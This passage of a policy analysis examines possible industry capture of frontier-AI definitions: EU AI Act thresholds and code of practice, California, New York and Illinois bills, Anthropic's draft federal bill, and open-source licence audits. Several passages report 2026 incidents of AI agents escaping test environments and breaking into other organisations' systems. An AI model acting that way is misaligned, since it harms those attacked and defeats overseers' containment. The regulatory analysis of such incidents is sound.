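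Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for developers, if these took place as the campaigners describe. The Commission had a reason to hold them, because developers know which tests are feasible and would have to run them. Wagner's account of information capture fits this case well, since a drafting group can come to share the views of the people it talks to most without anyone intending it.

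The investigation provides better evidence that access was unequal than that it affected the code. To show that the workshops caused discrimination to be moved out of the mandatory list, the campaigners would need to show that a company asked for the change and find some sign that the chairs acted on the request. They also published in April, more than two months before the final code.

The companies' reactions complicate the charge that developers captured the code. Meta had attended the workshops, yet in July PPC Land reported that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta's refusal would be odd if the developers had captured the code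 together, but it is easier to explain if they differ in what they want or if Meta hoped for an even weaker code.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when it gained the power to penalise companies, demand information and order a company to reduce a risk. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

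The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act, did not change these definitions. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks every amendment and shows none in Article 51, where the presumption still starts at 10^25. The *Key concerns* paper had called for 10^26 by a date almost a year earlier.

The Commission may soon test its new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers were already arguing that such testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

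The argument starts from Article 3's exclusion of models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. On this reading, a company could run its most powerful model internally for months with no duties under the Act, however dangerous the tests. But under a recital, the exclusion covers only models used solely for those purposes, and models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals guide interpretation but can't override articles, so the question is open. The duty to notify the Commission before training ends also suggests that the Act applies before release.

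The research argument is much weaker for a model that is already on sale, and one of the less noticed changes of 2025 may work against developers here. In April the AI Office would have treated a company's own large modification of its model as a new model, but in July the Commission decided that everything a company builds from the same pre-training run remains one model. This saved developers from starting their paperwork again. It also lets the Commission argue, when a company tests an upgraded version of a released model, that the model left the research phase long ago.

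*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the April and July texts by the law firm Orrick, notes that Commission officials had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The omission suits developers, but there is no documented request for it, and officials may have run out of time before the duties began in August 2025.

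It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident that a company must report. The Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Theft of a model's parameters clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether this wording covers a model that breaks into somebody else's computers during a test. If it doesn't, the company must report the break-in only if it led to one of the harms in the Act's general definition of a serious incident, such as serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that believed its test had done no such harm could decide that it had nothing to report.

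## The frontier threshold in American bills, 2023 to 2026

American lawmakers have argued much less than EU negotiators about where to set the compute threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set it at 10^26 operations, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed all use that number. Legislators have instead changed the conditions around it, such as how much a developer must spend or earn before the duties apply, and who may later revise the threshold.

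| Text | Compute line | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | None, but a line of 10^23 for biological data |
| SB 1047 before June 2024 | 10^26 | Also covers models of similar performance |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | 10^26 | Compute must also cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, summer 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
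| RAISE Act as first written | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million; also covers distilled models |
| RAISE Act after March 2026 | 10^26 | California's wording |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | 10^26 | Matches California |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending |

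### A provisional number

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both figures applied only until the Commerce Secretary worked out better technical conditions. The order gives no reason for either number. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for that threshold.

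President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but by then California's legislators had borrowed from it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill, in February 2024. Its June 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a large computing cluster by two figures from the order, a network speed above 100 gigabits a second and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

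There is little reason to suspect capture in the choice of 10^26, because legislators who copy a federal figure don't need a lobbyist to suggest it. But they left out the lower federal threshold for biological models. In 2024, a company training a specialised model on DNA with 5 × 10^24 operations would have had to report to the Commerce Department. None of the state laws covers that model, because they apply only to general models above 10^26. The omission may simply reflect the bills' focus on general systems.

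### SB 1047: from performance to cost

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond reporting by requiring a company, before it trained a covered model, to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. A senior officer would have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also put duties on companies that supply computing power. The duties on developers gave them a strong reason to care which models the bill covered.

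In the spring of 2024 the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The second route would have lowered the effective compute threshold as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model matching the 2024 standard would have taken about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, and the bill would still have covered it.

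On 5 June 2024 legislators deleted that clause and added a cost test. Training now had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. On the European Commission's assumptions for the H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that run costs $112 million and the model is covered, but at $1.50 an hour it costs $84 million and the model is not covered. At $1 an hour, a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations without any duties. The old wording would have lowered the compute threshold over time, while the new wording would have raised it whenever computing got cheaper. An inflation adjustment from 2026 would also have raised the dollar figure.

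The deletion helped small developers and anyone who expected to reach high performance cheaply. But the deleted clause was flawed because the duties began before training, so a company would have had to predict its model's performance to know whether it was breaking the law. An official with no sympathy for the industry could have wanted a clearer test. The amended bill does not identify anyone who asked for the change, so the first two parts of the capture test remain unproven.

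The June text also changed a provision that let developers exempt themselves. A company could avoid most of the duties by determining that its model lacked a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to help cause harms such as mass-casualty weapons. The earlier wording required the company to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. The new wording required only "reasonable assurance", which under a new definition did not mean practical certainty. A company that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The exemption affected coverage at least as much as the cost test did, because developers decided for themselves whether they qualified.

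A later version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would instead have authorised the Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds by regulation. If the agency had not acted by January 2027, the existing definition would have stayed in force. This power resembled the European Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold, and it would have given developers an agency to lobby after enactment.

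Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

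Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the outcome OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted, as all three had opposed the bill. His stated reasons only partly matched theirs. His concern about dangerous small models would normally be a reason to want wider coverage, but a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and an added revenue condition. That law also leaves out small specialised models. This inconsistency makes it likely that he vetoed SB 1047 because of the weight of its duties rather than where it set the threshold. It doesn't show whether companies persuaded him or whether he had his own fears for the state's economy.

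### SB 53: changes made to meet opposition

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to implement their report. The bill at first used only the compute threshold. During the summer the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Further amendments followed on 5 September.

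In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than a dozen changes made since it last passed the bill and introduced them with the words "To address opposition concerns". Three of the changes concern who and what the law covers.

The first raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had the full set of duties under the summer version, but under the final law it has only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

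The second change removed foundation models below the compute line from the law's reporting rules. A distilled model below the line is therefore exempt, even when its developer is covered because of the larger model it was distilled from. The final text only encourages companies to report critical incidents involving such models.

The third removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, the definition of a developer subject to the law, and replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology to the legislature.

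Other changes weakened the duties and penalties attached to the definitions. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped. Companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally became confidential. The committee also recorded that some kinds of "critical safety incident" now required actual harm. For example, in the final wording, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

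The committee listed five opponents, all business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The association's European arm had pressed EU negotiators not to regulate models. Civil society groups, unions and one frontier developer, Anthropic, supported the bill.

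This is the best-documented case in the American record for the first two parts of the capture test. Companies' representatives objected, and the committee attributed the changes to objections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the law was weaker after industry lobbying. However, the committee did not match each change to the group that wanted it, and it warned that some groups might not have updated their positions. Wiener also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill, so some of the changes may have been meant to satisfy Newsom.

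The third part, harm, has to be judged separately for each change. The higher revenue threshold is hard to condemn, because one of the law's stated aims was to spare companies behind the frontier, and few companies with modest revenue can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. But a company earning $400 million is hardly the small startup that the committee wanted to protect in the summer, and the analysis doesn't include a count of the companies between the two figures.

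Dropping the smaller models did more damage to the law's purpose, because it exempted capable distilled models along with weak ones. This change can also be defended. A company with one large model may release dozens of small ones that translate text or sort email, and officials would learn very little from reports on all of them. Legislators could have met that objection by continuing to cover distilled models only if their abilities came close to the parent's.

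Removing the Attorney General's power will probably matter most in the long run, but it is unclear which companies will benefit. An Attorney General could have used the power to extend the law to developers of efficient models below 10^26, which companies had an obvious reason to prevent, or to spare smaller companies as ordinary models grew past the line. There is also a fair argument that prosecutors should not decide the reach of the laws they enforce. Removing the power made any change slow, which protects whichever companies the current line favours.

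Together, the September changes are a plausible case of weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The industry probably narrowed the law, but Californians are still better off with it than without it. The three changes don't look like a barrier against small rivals, since each either exempted somebody or left the threshold where it was.

Anthropic's support makes it harder to treat developers as a single group. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups and wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. That fits Dickinson's suspicion that large companies turn their own practices into law. But those practices put some burden on Anthropic, and praising exemptions for smaller competitors would be strange if its aim was to burden them.

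### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act started from the same 10^26 threshold but added a floor of $100 million in compute cost, like the one in SB 1047, and covered models made by distillation. The March 2026 amendments removed both additions and substituted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Deleting the cost floor made the law stricter, because it no longer loosens as computing gets cheaper. Deleting the distillation clause weakened it, because a developer now owes no transparency report on a distilled version of its frontier model, which may be the version most people use. If developers had dictated the amendments, they would have had little reason to give up the cost floor. A simpler explanation is that New York wanted the same text in both states. Companies that operate in both had a reason to want that too, but that isn't evidence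 that they brought it about.

The copying still matters for capture, because it spread a concession that trade groups won in California to two other states without anyone having to ask for it again. California's legislators had already dropped distilled models from their law in September 2025, while responding to the opposition. New York then adopted the result, and Illinois's SB 315 matches it. Anthropic has advocated for laws of this kind in all three states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, finds that they all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and it calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

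Congress has no frontier law, but the first serious federal draft, the Great American AI Act, used a frontier definition that matches California's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. They opened a public inbox for comments, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The draft became the basis of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

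By then, developers were offering Congress their own schemes, and OpenAI had published a federal blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed it in detail and found that it specified preemption, the part that would override state laws, far more fully than the definitions of thresholds. A vague threshold serves a company's interests if state laws disappear at once and the federal threshold is set later, through technical work in which the company will take part. The review didn't accuse OpenAI of planning this, and a blueprint is an early document. But the order matters, because companies have no reason to hurry a federal threshold once Congress has overridden the state ones.

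### Anthropic's lower line

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) proposed an exact definition in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover a developer that develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually, and a test based on capabilities might follow as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

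Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed on 16 October that company representatives had been showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the proposal. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework into legislative language and had been shared with a small number of congressional offices. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he explained that policymakers had wanted to see what the ideas would look like as a bill.

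David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the compute threshold the next day. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued on 30 November that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones.

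Sacks leaves out one of the definition's two conditions. Under the framework's wording, a startup that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research has no duties. If it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have the lighter duties under California's SB 53 but still none under the framework. If the leaked bill keeps both conditions, as Cimino's description implies, the low compute threshold does not by itself bring small companies under the law.

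The word "eventually" makes Sacks's case stronger. As computing gets cheaper, nearly every serious AI company will pass 10^25, and only the dollar conditions will determine which companies are covered. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while AI revenue is growing much faster. The spending condition could also cover a young company that has no sales but has raised billions for research, which many people would still call a startup.

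The framework is also ambiguous about companies that build on other people's models. If a software company earns $600 million from AI and adapts an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, it isn't clear whether the company "develops" a model requiring more than 10^25 operations. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as new only if fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original compute, and the European Commission uses a cutoff of one third. Without a rule like these, the framework's threshold could cover many companies that never trained a large model, which is close to what Sacks fears.

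He would rather let courts hold companies liable for defective products than have an approval regime for AI in general, Constantin reported in September (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Moving the threshold to 10^27 would therefore address only part of his objection.

Anthropic could reply that its proposal would burden it more than most companies, which is partly true. In August the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), so it is far above the dollar conditions, and the framework would scale penalties with global revenue. Anthropic also disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a 10^25 threshold would cover some of its models that the state definitions miss. The disclosure also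 weakens Sacks's description of the frontier as 10^27 operations.

But a company that spends more on compliance can still spend a smaller share of its revenue. If compliance cost a covered company $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.015% for one earning $65 billion. Anthropic also already publishes risk assessments and documentation of the kind the framework requires, so its additional cost would be smaller than a newcomer's. The companies with the most to lose are those just past $500 million in revenue with efficient models trained using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The barrier theory predicts that an established developer would ask for a lower compute threshold that burdens these companies, although the dollar conditions exempt the smallest rivals from the duties and so spare them the harm.

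Safety advocates objected instead to what the definition would trigger. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that the draft let outside evaluators certify themselves, with no licensing or standards. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the evidence would have to point to a catastrophe from a short list of causes, with at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

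The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In the June framework, Anthropic had accepted preemption only if it came with a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as its own proposals, and it had suggested standards and possibly licences for evaluators. The leaked draft included preemption but left out the standards. Cimino responded that the text did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law and called its preemption language "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft.

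Becker's letter to the Senate asked for one figure, whereas here a regulated company wrote the whole bill, so the first part of the test is very well documented. The second part fails for now, because Congress has adopted nothing. If Congress adopts the draft, both kinds of capture could occur in the same law. The wider definition would burden some mid-sized competitors, and the weak enforcement would spare every company the definition covered, including Anthropic. The law would also replace the state definitions with a single federal one that no state legislature could correct.

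### California's review of November 2026

California's definition may change before Congress acts. Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up new safety plans, after AI models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems that summer. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

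The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's life, and authority to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, none of whom was listed as working for a frontier developer. Three are professors, and the fourth, Jason Goldman, was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later served in the White House.

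The announced recommendations attach no compute figure to the new duties. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI developers", while the promised oversight concerns "powerful AI models". Read literally, the first phrase would remove the 10^26 threshold for the baseline standards and cover every small AI developer in the state. Legislators are unlikely to go that far, so somebody will have to decide which developers "all" includes and which models are "powerful", a question SB 53 had settled with a number.

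They also restore some of what opponents had removed, including independent audits, which were dropped from SB 53 in September 2025 and are now back as mandatory outside oversight. Newsom's advisers also want broader incident reporting. Under the narrowed definition, if a model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody, the incident would generally be reportable only if the model also deceived its developer or the damage was catastrophic. If capture did narrow the 2025 law, the 2026 incidents gave officials a reason to undo part of that narrowing, much as Stigler's account would suggest once the public starts paying attention.

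Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first yearly report is due by 1 January. In 2025, the report seemed a weak substitute for the Attorney General's power, but it will reach legislators just as they start rewriting the law.

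The officials and researchers who shape that work know the developers well. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) argues that the choice of companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. One contributor to the report has since moved to the state emergency office that receives incident reports, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. They changed jobs after doing the work, so the moves cast little doubt on the report, but they do show that the state and the companies recruit from the same small pool of people. That makes Wagner's question about independent sources of information a practical one for the legislators who will write the next definition.

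## Audits of who claims an exemption: open models and hiring tools

Once a law takes effect, the best evidence about its definitions comes from audits, in which researchers or officials compare a set of models or companies with what a definition requires. An audit can show how companies use a category and whether they misclassify themselves. It can't show why lawmakers wrote the category that way, so it can help with only the last of the capture test's three parts, harm to the rule's purpose.

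Under two definitions that researchers have audited, the company that stands to gain is the first to judge whether the rules apply to it. One is the EU's open source exemption, which in theory seemed the least open to capture because anyone can read a licence. The other is New York City's definition of a hiring algorithm, which depends on facts that only the employer knows.

### What the open source exemption removes

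A provider that qualifies does not have to appoint an EU representative, document for the authorities how it trained and tested the model, or write documentation for companies that build on it. It must still have a copyright policy and a training summary because, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines, publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

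The lawmakers' reason for the exemption, given in Recital 102, is that a model is highly transparent once its provider has published the parameters, the architecture and information about usage, which makes further paperwork seem unnecessary.

The provider also can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional support. The Commission reads "charge" broadly. A company fails this condition if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it lets academics use the model free but bills businesses. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure.

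This relief ends when a model counts as posing systemic risk. A company that trains its next open model with more than 10^25 operations therefore takes on both the ordinary documentation and the systemic-risk work, unless it rebuts the presumption that the model poses such a risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, an open licence alone does not excuse such a model. The exemption therefore probably does not cover the strongest open models. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a review by a British industry body, describes Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 as a challenger to the best frontier models, and the systemic-risk category is meant for models of that standard.

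Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems (finished products, as opposed to models) from the whole Act if their makers release them under open licences, except for high-risk, prohibited and certain other uses. People who argue about "the open source exemption" often mean this broader one.

The model exemption is worth little to a large company. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, licenses them to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, so the duty to have a representative in the EU would add little work. The documentation duties would take more work, mostly because Meta would have to write down how it trained each model.

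### Three texts side by side

The Act does not adopt an outside definition of open source. The best-known is from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998 and approves licences that meet it. In 2024 it issued version 1.0 of a definition for AI. The most disputed case is Meta's Llama. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) was the current version of its licence when the Commission wrote its guidelines.

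| Subject | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Open Source Initiative, version 1.0 | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Any use, though proportionate safety limits are allowed | Any purpose, without asking permission | Meta's use policy applies; the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| Who gets access | Anyone, with no unfair discrimination by country | Anyone | No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |
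| Changes to the model | Free | Free, for any purpose | Allowed |
| Passing it on | Free, with credit or same-terms conditions allowed | Free, with same-terms conditions allowed | Allowed with the licence attached, a "Built with Llama" notice and a naming rule |
| Weights | Public | Public | Public |
| Code | Information on architecture and usage | Complete code for training and running the system | Whatever code Meta distributes |
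| Training data | A public summary | Enough detail to build a substantially equivalent system | Nothing required of Meta |

The Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative on code and data, and only slightly less on use. Llama meets neither standard on use.

The best-known restriction in the Llama licence applies to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. They must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. The test applies once, so a start-up that builds on Llama 4 and reaches 800 million users two years later keeps its rights to Llama 4, though it would need permission for any version released after that on the same terms. The clause was therefore aimed at a few companies that were already very large and that compete with Meta.

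The naming rule is milder. A developer that uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model must start that model's name with "Llama" if it distributes the model. The Commission accepts terms that ensure attribution, but its guidelines don't address whether a compulsory name is acceptable.

The European restriction is harder to reconcile with the Act. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, individuals and companies based in the EU do not get the licence's basic rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Commission allows identity checks for safety, but not if they unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A licence that excludes the whole EU can hardly count as open there.

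The restriction doesn't free Meta from the Act either. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly bars its model from the EU market, including as part of other companies' products, passes the provider's duties to whoever brings the model into that market. But Meta tells customers that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing these models in Europe. On the Commission's reading, Meta would probably remain the provider and have no exemption.

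Under a rarely discussed clause, a company loses its Llama licence if it sues Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the company's intellectual property. A newspaper that sued Meta over its articles, for example, would have to stop using the model. It is hard to call a licence with this condition free, but neither the Act nor the Open Source Initiative's definition directly addresses such clauses.

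Meta's use policy would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Whether the policy meets the Act's standard depends on each term, since the Commission accepts only proportionate limits on dangerous uses. A ban on helping to make weapons should pass, but the ban on generating fake reviews is more doubtful.

### What the openness audits found

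Most later audits start from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's (2024) survey, *Rethinking open source generative AI*. The survey covers more than 45 systems that their makers called open, and scores each one on 14 dimensions, from training data to scientific and technical documentation. A dimension counts 1 if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and the systems are ranked by their total score.

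Many of the systems were open in their weights at best. Their makers published the trained parameters but withheld information about the data used for training and fine-tuning. Recital 102, however, presumes that a model with public weights and some accompanying information is highly transparent. Published weights let people run and alter a model, but they don't show what data it was trained on. The exemption excuses providers from documenting the training process, and many "open" releases leave that information out.

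The presumption suits developers who would rather not discuss their data, but the audit contains no evidence that they asked for it. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025, Open Source Initiative copy), a letter from members of the European Parliament, credits the idea of an open source exemption to Parliament, which wanted to give the open source community room to experiment.

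The survey has grown into a public database, the European Open Source AI Index (2025). Its September 2025 entry for Llama 4 finds an adequate model card but no datasheet (a document describing the training data), no peer-reviewed paper and no licence that the Open Source Initiative recognises. The developer interface that Meta offers elsewhere wasn't available in the EU. In December 2025 the index judged the Mistral 3 family, which includes a model with 675 billion parameters, "lightweight on openness", although it welcomed a strong European model. It had earlier called Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, the least open of the "open" assistants. The index traces mislabelling to 2018, when Google marketed its language model BERT as open source.

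Other auditors weigh the components of openness differently. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched an openness index in December 2025. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, came first with 89 out of 100 because the institute publishes weights, training data and code under permissive licences. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, which Artificial Analysis still called highly open. Nvidia had released large training data sets, tools and detailed technical reports with the model. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* rates each component from 0 to 3 and averages the scores for pre-training data and for data used afterwards. A developer that scored 3 for pre-training data and 0 for later data would get 1.5 for data overall.

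A company's standing can depend on which questions the auditors ask. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave Meta a point in its *Meta Transparency Report* for explaining that it acquires data through public sources, licensing and its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. The European index checks for a datasheet and finds none. Both results are correct, because Meta names the kinds of source it uses but doesn't give enough detail for a reader to rebuild the data set.

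Counting licences is easier than measuring openness. In October 2025, the GitHub user gabtos presented preliminary results from a sample of published models. About 28% carried Apache 2.0 or MIT, the two most popular licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and 3% carried Creative Commons attribution licences. The licence was "unknown" for 58%. The remaining 11% or so were under other terms, including licences that restrict use, which the study found increasingly common for flagship models.

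Under the Act, a model without a licence can't qualify for the exemption because nobody has permission to use it. But many of the unlicensed models are probably small experiments or modified copies that fall outside the general-purpose category and need no exemption, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of developers are breaking the rules.

These audits measure who calls a model open, which is a marketing claim, not who claims the legal exemption. The Commission's guidelines don't require a company to declare that it is relying on the exemption, so an outsider can't compile a list of claimants to check. A high openness score also doesn't show that a model qualifies, because the Act's test is yes or no. A model with published data and code could fail because of one licence clause about user numbers, while one under an Apache licence could pass even if its developer disclosed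 almost nothing about its data.

The earlier prediction that companies would rarely make unjustified claims to this exemption, or would correct them quickly, was wrong about the words "open source". The 700 million user clause appeared in the Llama 2 licence of July 2023 and remained in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and the Llama 4 licence of April 2025, although critics pointed it out at every stage. Anyone could check the claim, and many people did, but no one with the power to act on it was responsible for doing so.

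### The contest over the term

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Fortune (2023) compared Mark Zuckerberg's claim in the announcement that "open source drives innovation" with the licence's clause on 700 million users. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, objected that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The paper also cites as a motive for the confusion that companies using the label can gain reputation and users without accepting the norms that go with it.

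A post on the Initiative's forum, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, later accused Meta of trying to redefine the term for its own benefit and called on the open source community to unite against it.

Some observers also suspected a legal motive. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, a post on a software developer's blog, found it credible that Meta used the term partly because the Act gives open source special treatment without requiring the Open Source Initiative's approval. Willison later added a correction from the analyst Steve O'Grady, who noted that Meta had done something similar with a custom licence for its React software in 2017, well before the Act. O'Grady's point is stronger, because Zuckerberg was already calling Llama open source in 2023, a year before the final Act appeared, and the relief it offered was small.

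The Open Source Initiative had to decide whether open source AI must include training data. Open source software makes its source code available to anyone. Critics held that the equivalent for AI must include the data, because without it nobody can fully study or rebuild a model. An article on All Things Open, a site for open source developers, disagreed on the grounds that source code contains explicit instructions, whereas data shape a model only through patterns. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* adds the practical objection that some data can't legally or ethically be shared.

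The resulting compromise requires a developer to publish its code and parameters, and to describe its data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover all the data, including data the developer can't share, and list where to obtain everything that is public or for sale. Unlike the critics' rule, this would let a hospital release an open source model trained on patient records without sharing the records, as long as it described them fully.

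Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* welcomed the definition but noted that someone would have to check individual systems as well as licences. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) reports repeated criticism that the definition does not require open data.

In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, begun by juliaferraioli, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbies. They wanted a graded measure with many parts, because a company that won one part would gain only a fraction of the score. But a law must eventually decide whether a company owes a document, so regulators would have to pick a passing score, and companies would again have a number to lobby over.

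The Open Source Initiative's final wording is consistent with their fear, since it does not require developers to release data. But it did not help Meta, because Llama fails its requirements on use, access and data information.

### The letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Eighteen were social democrats, and others came from the centre-right, liberal, Green and Left groups. They included Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act. They complained that "a handful of very large AI companies" were calling their AI open source while restricting its use to hold back competitors, and named Meta. They asked the Commission to make clear that such systems don't qualify.

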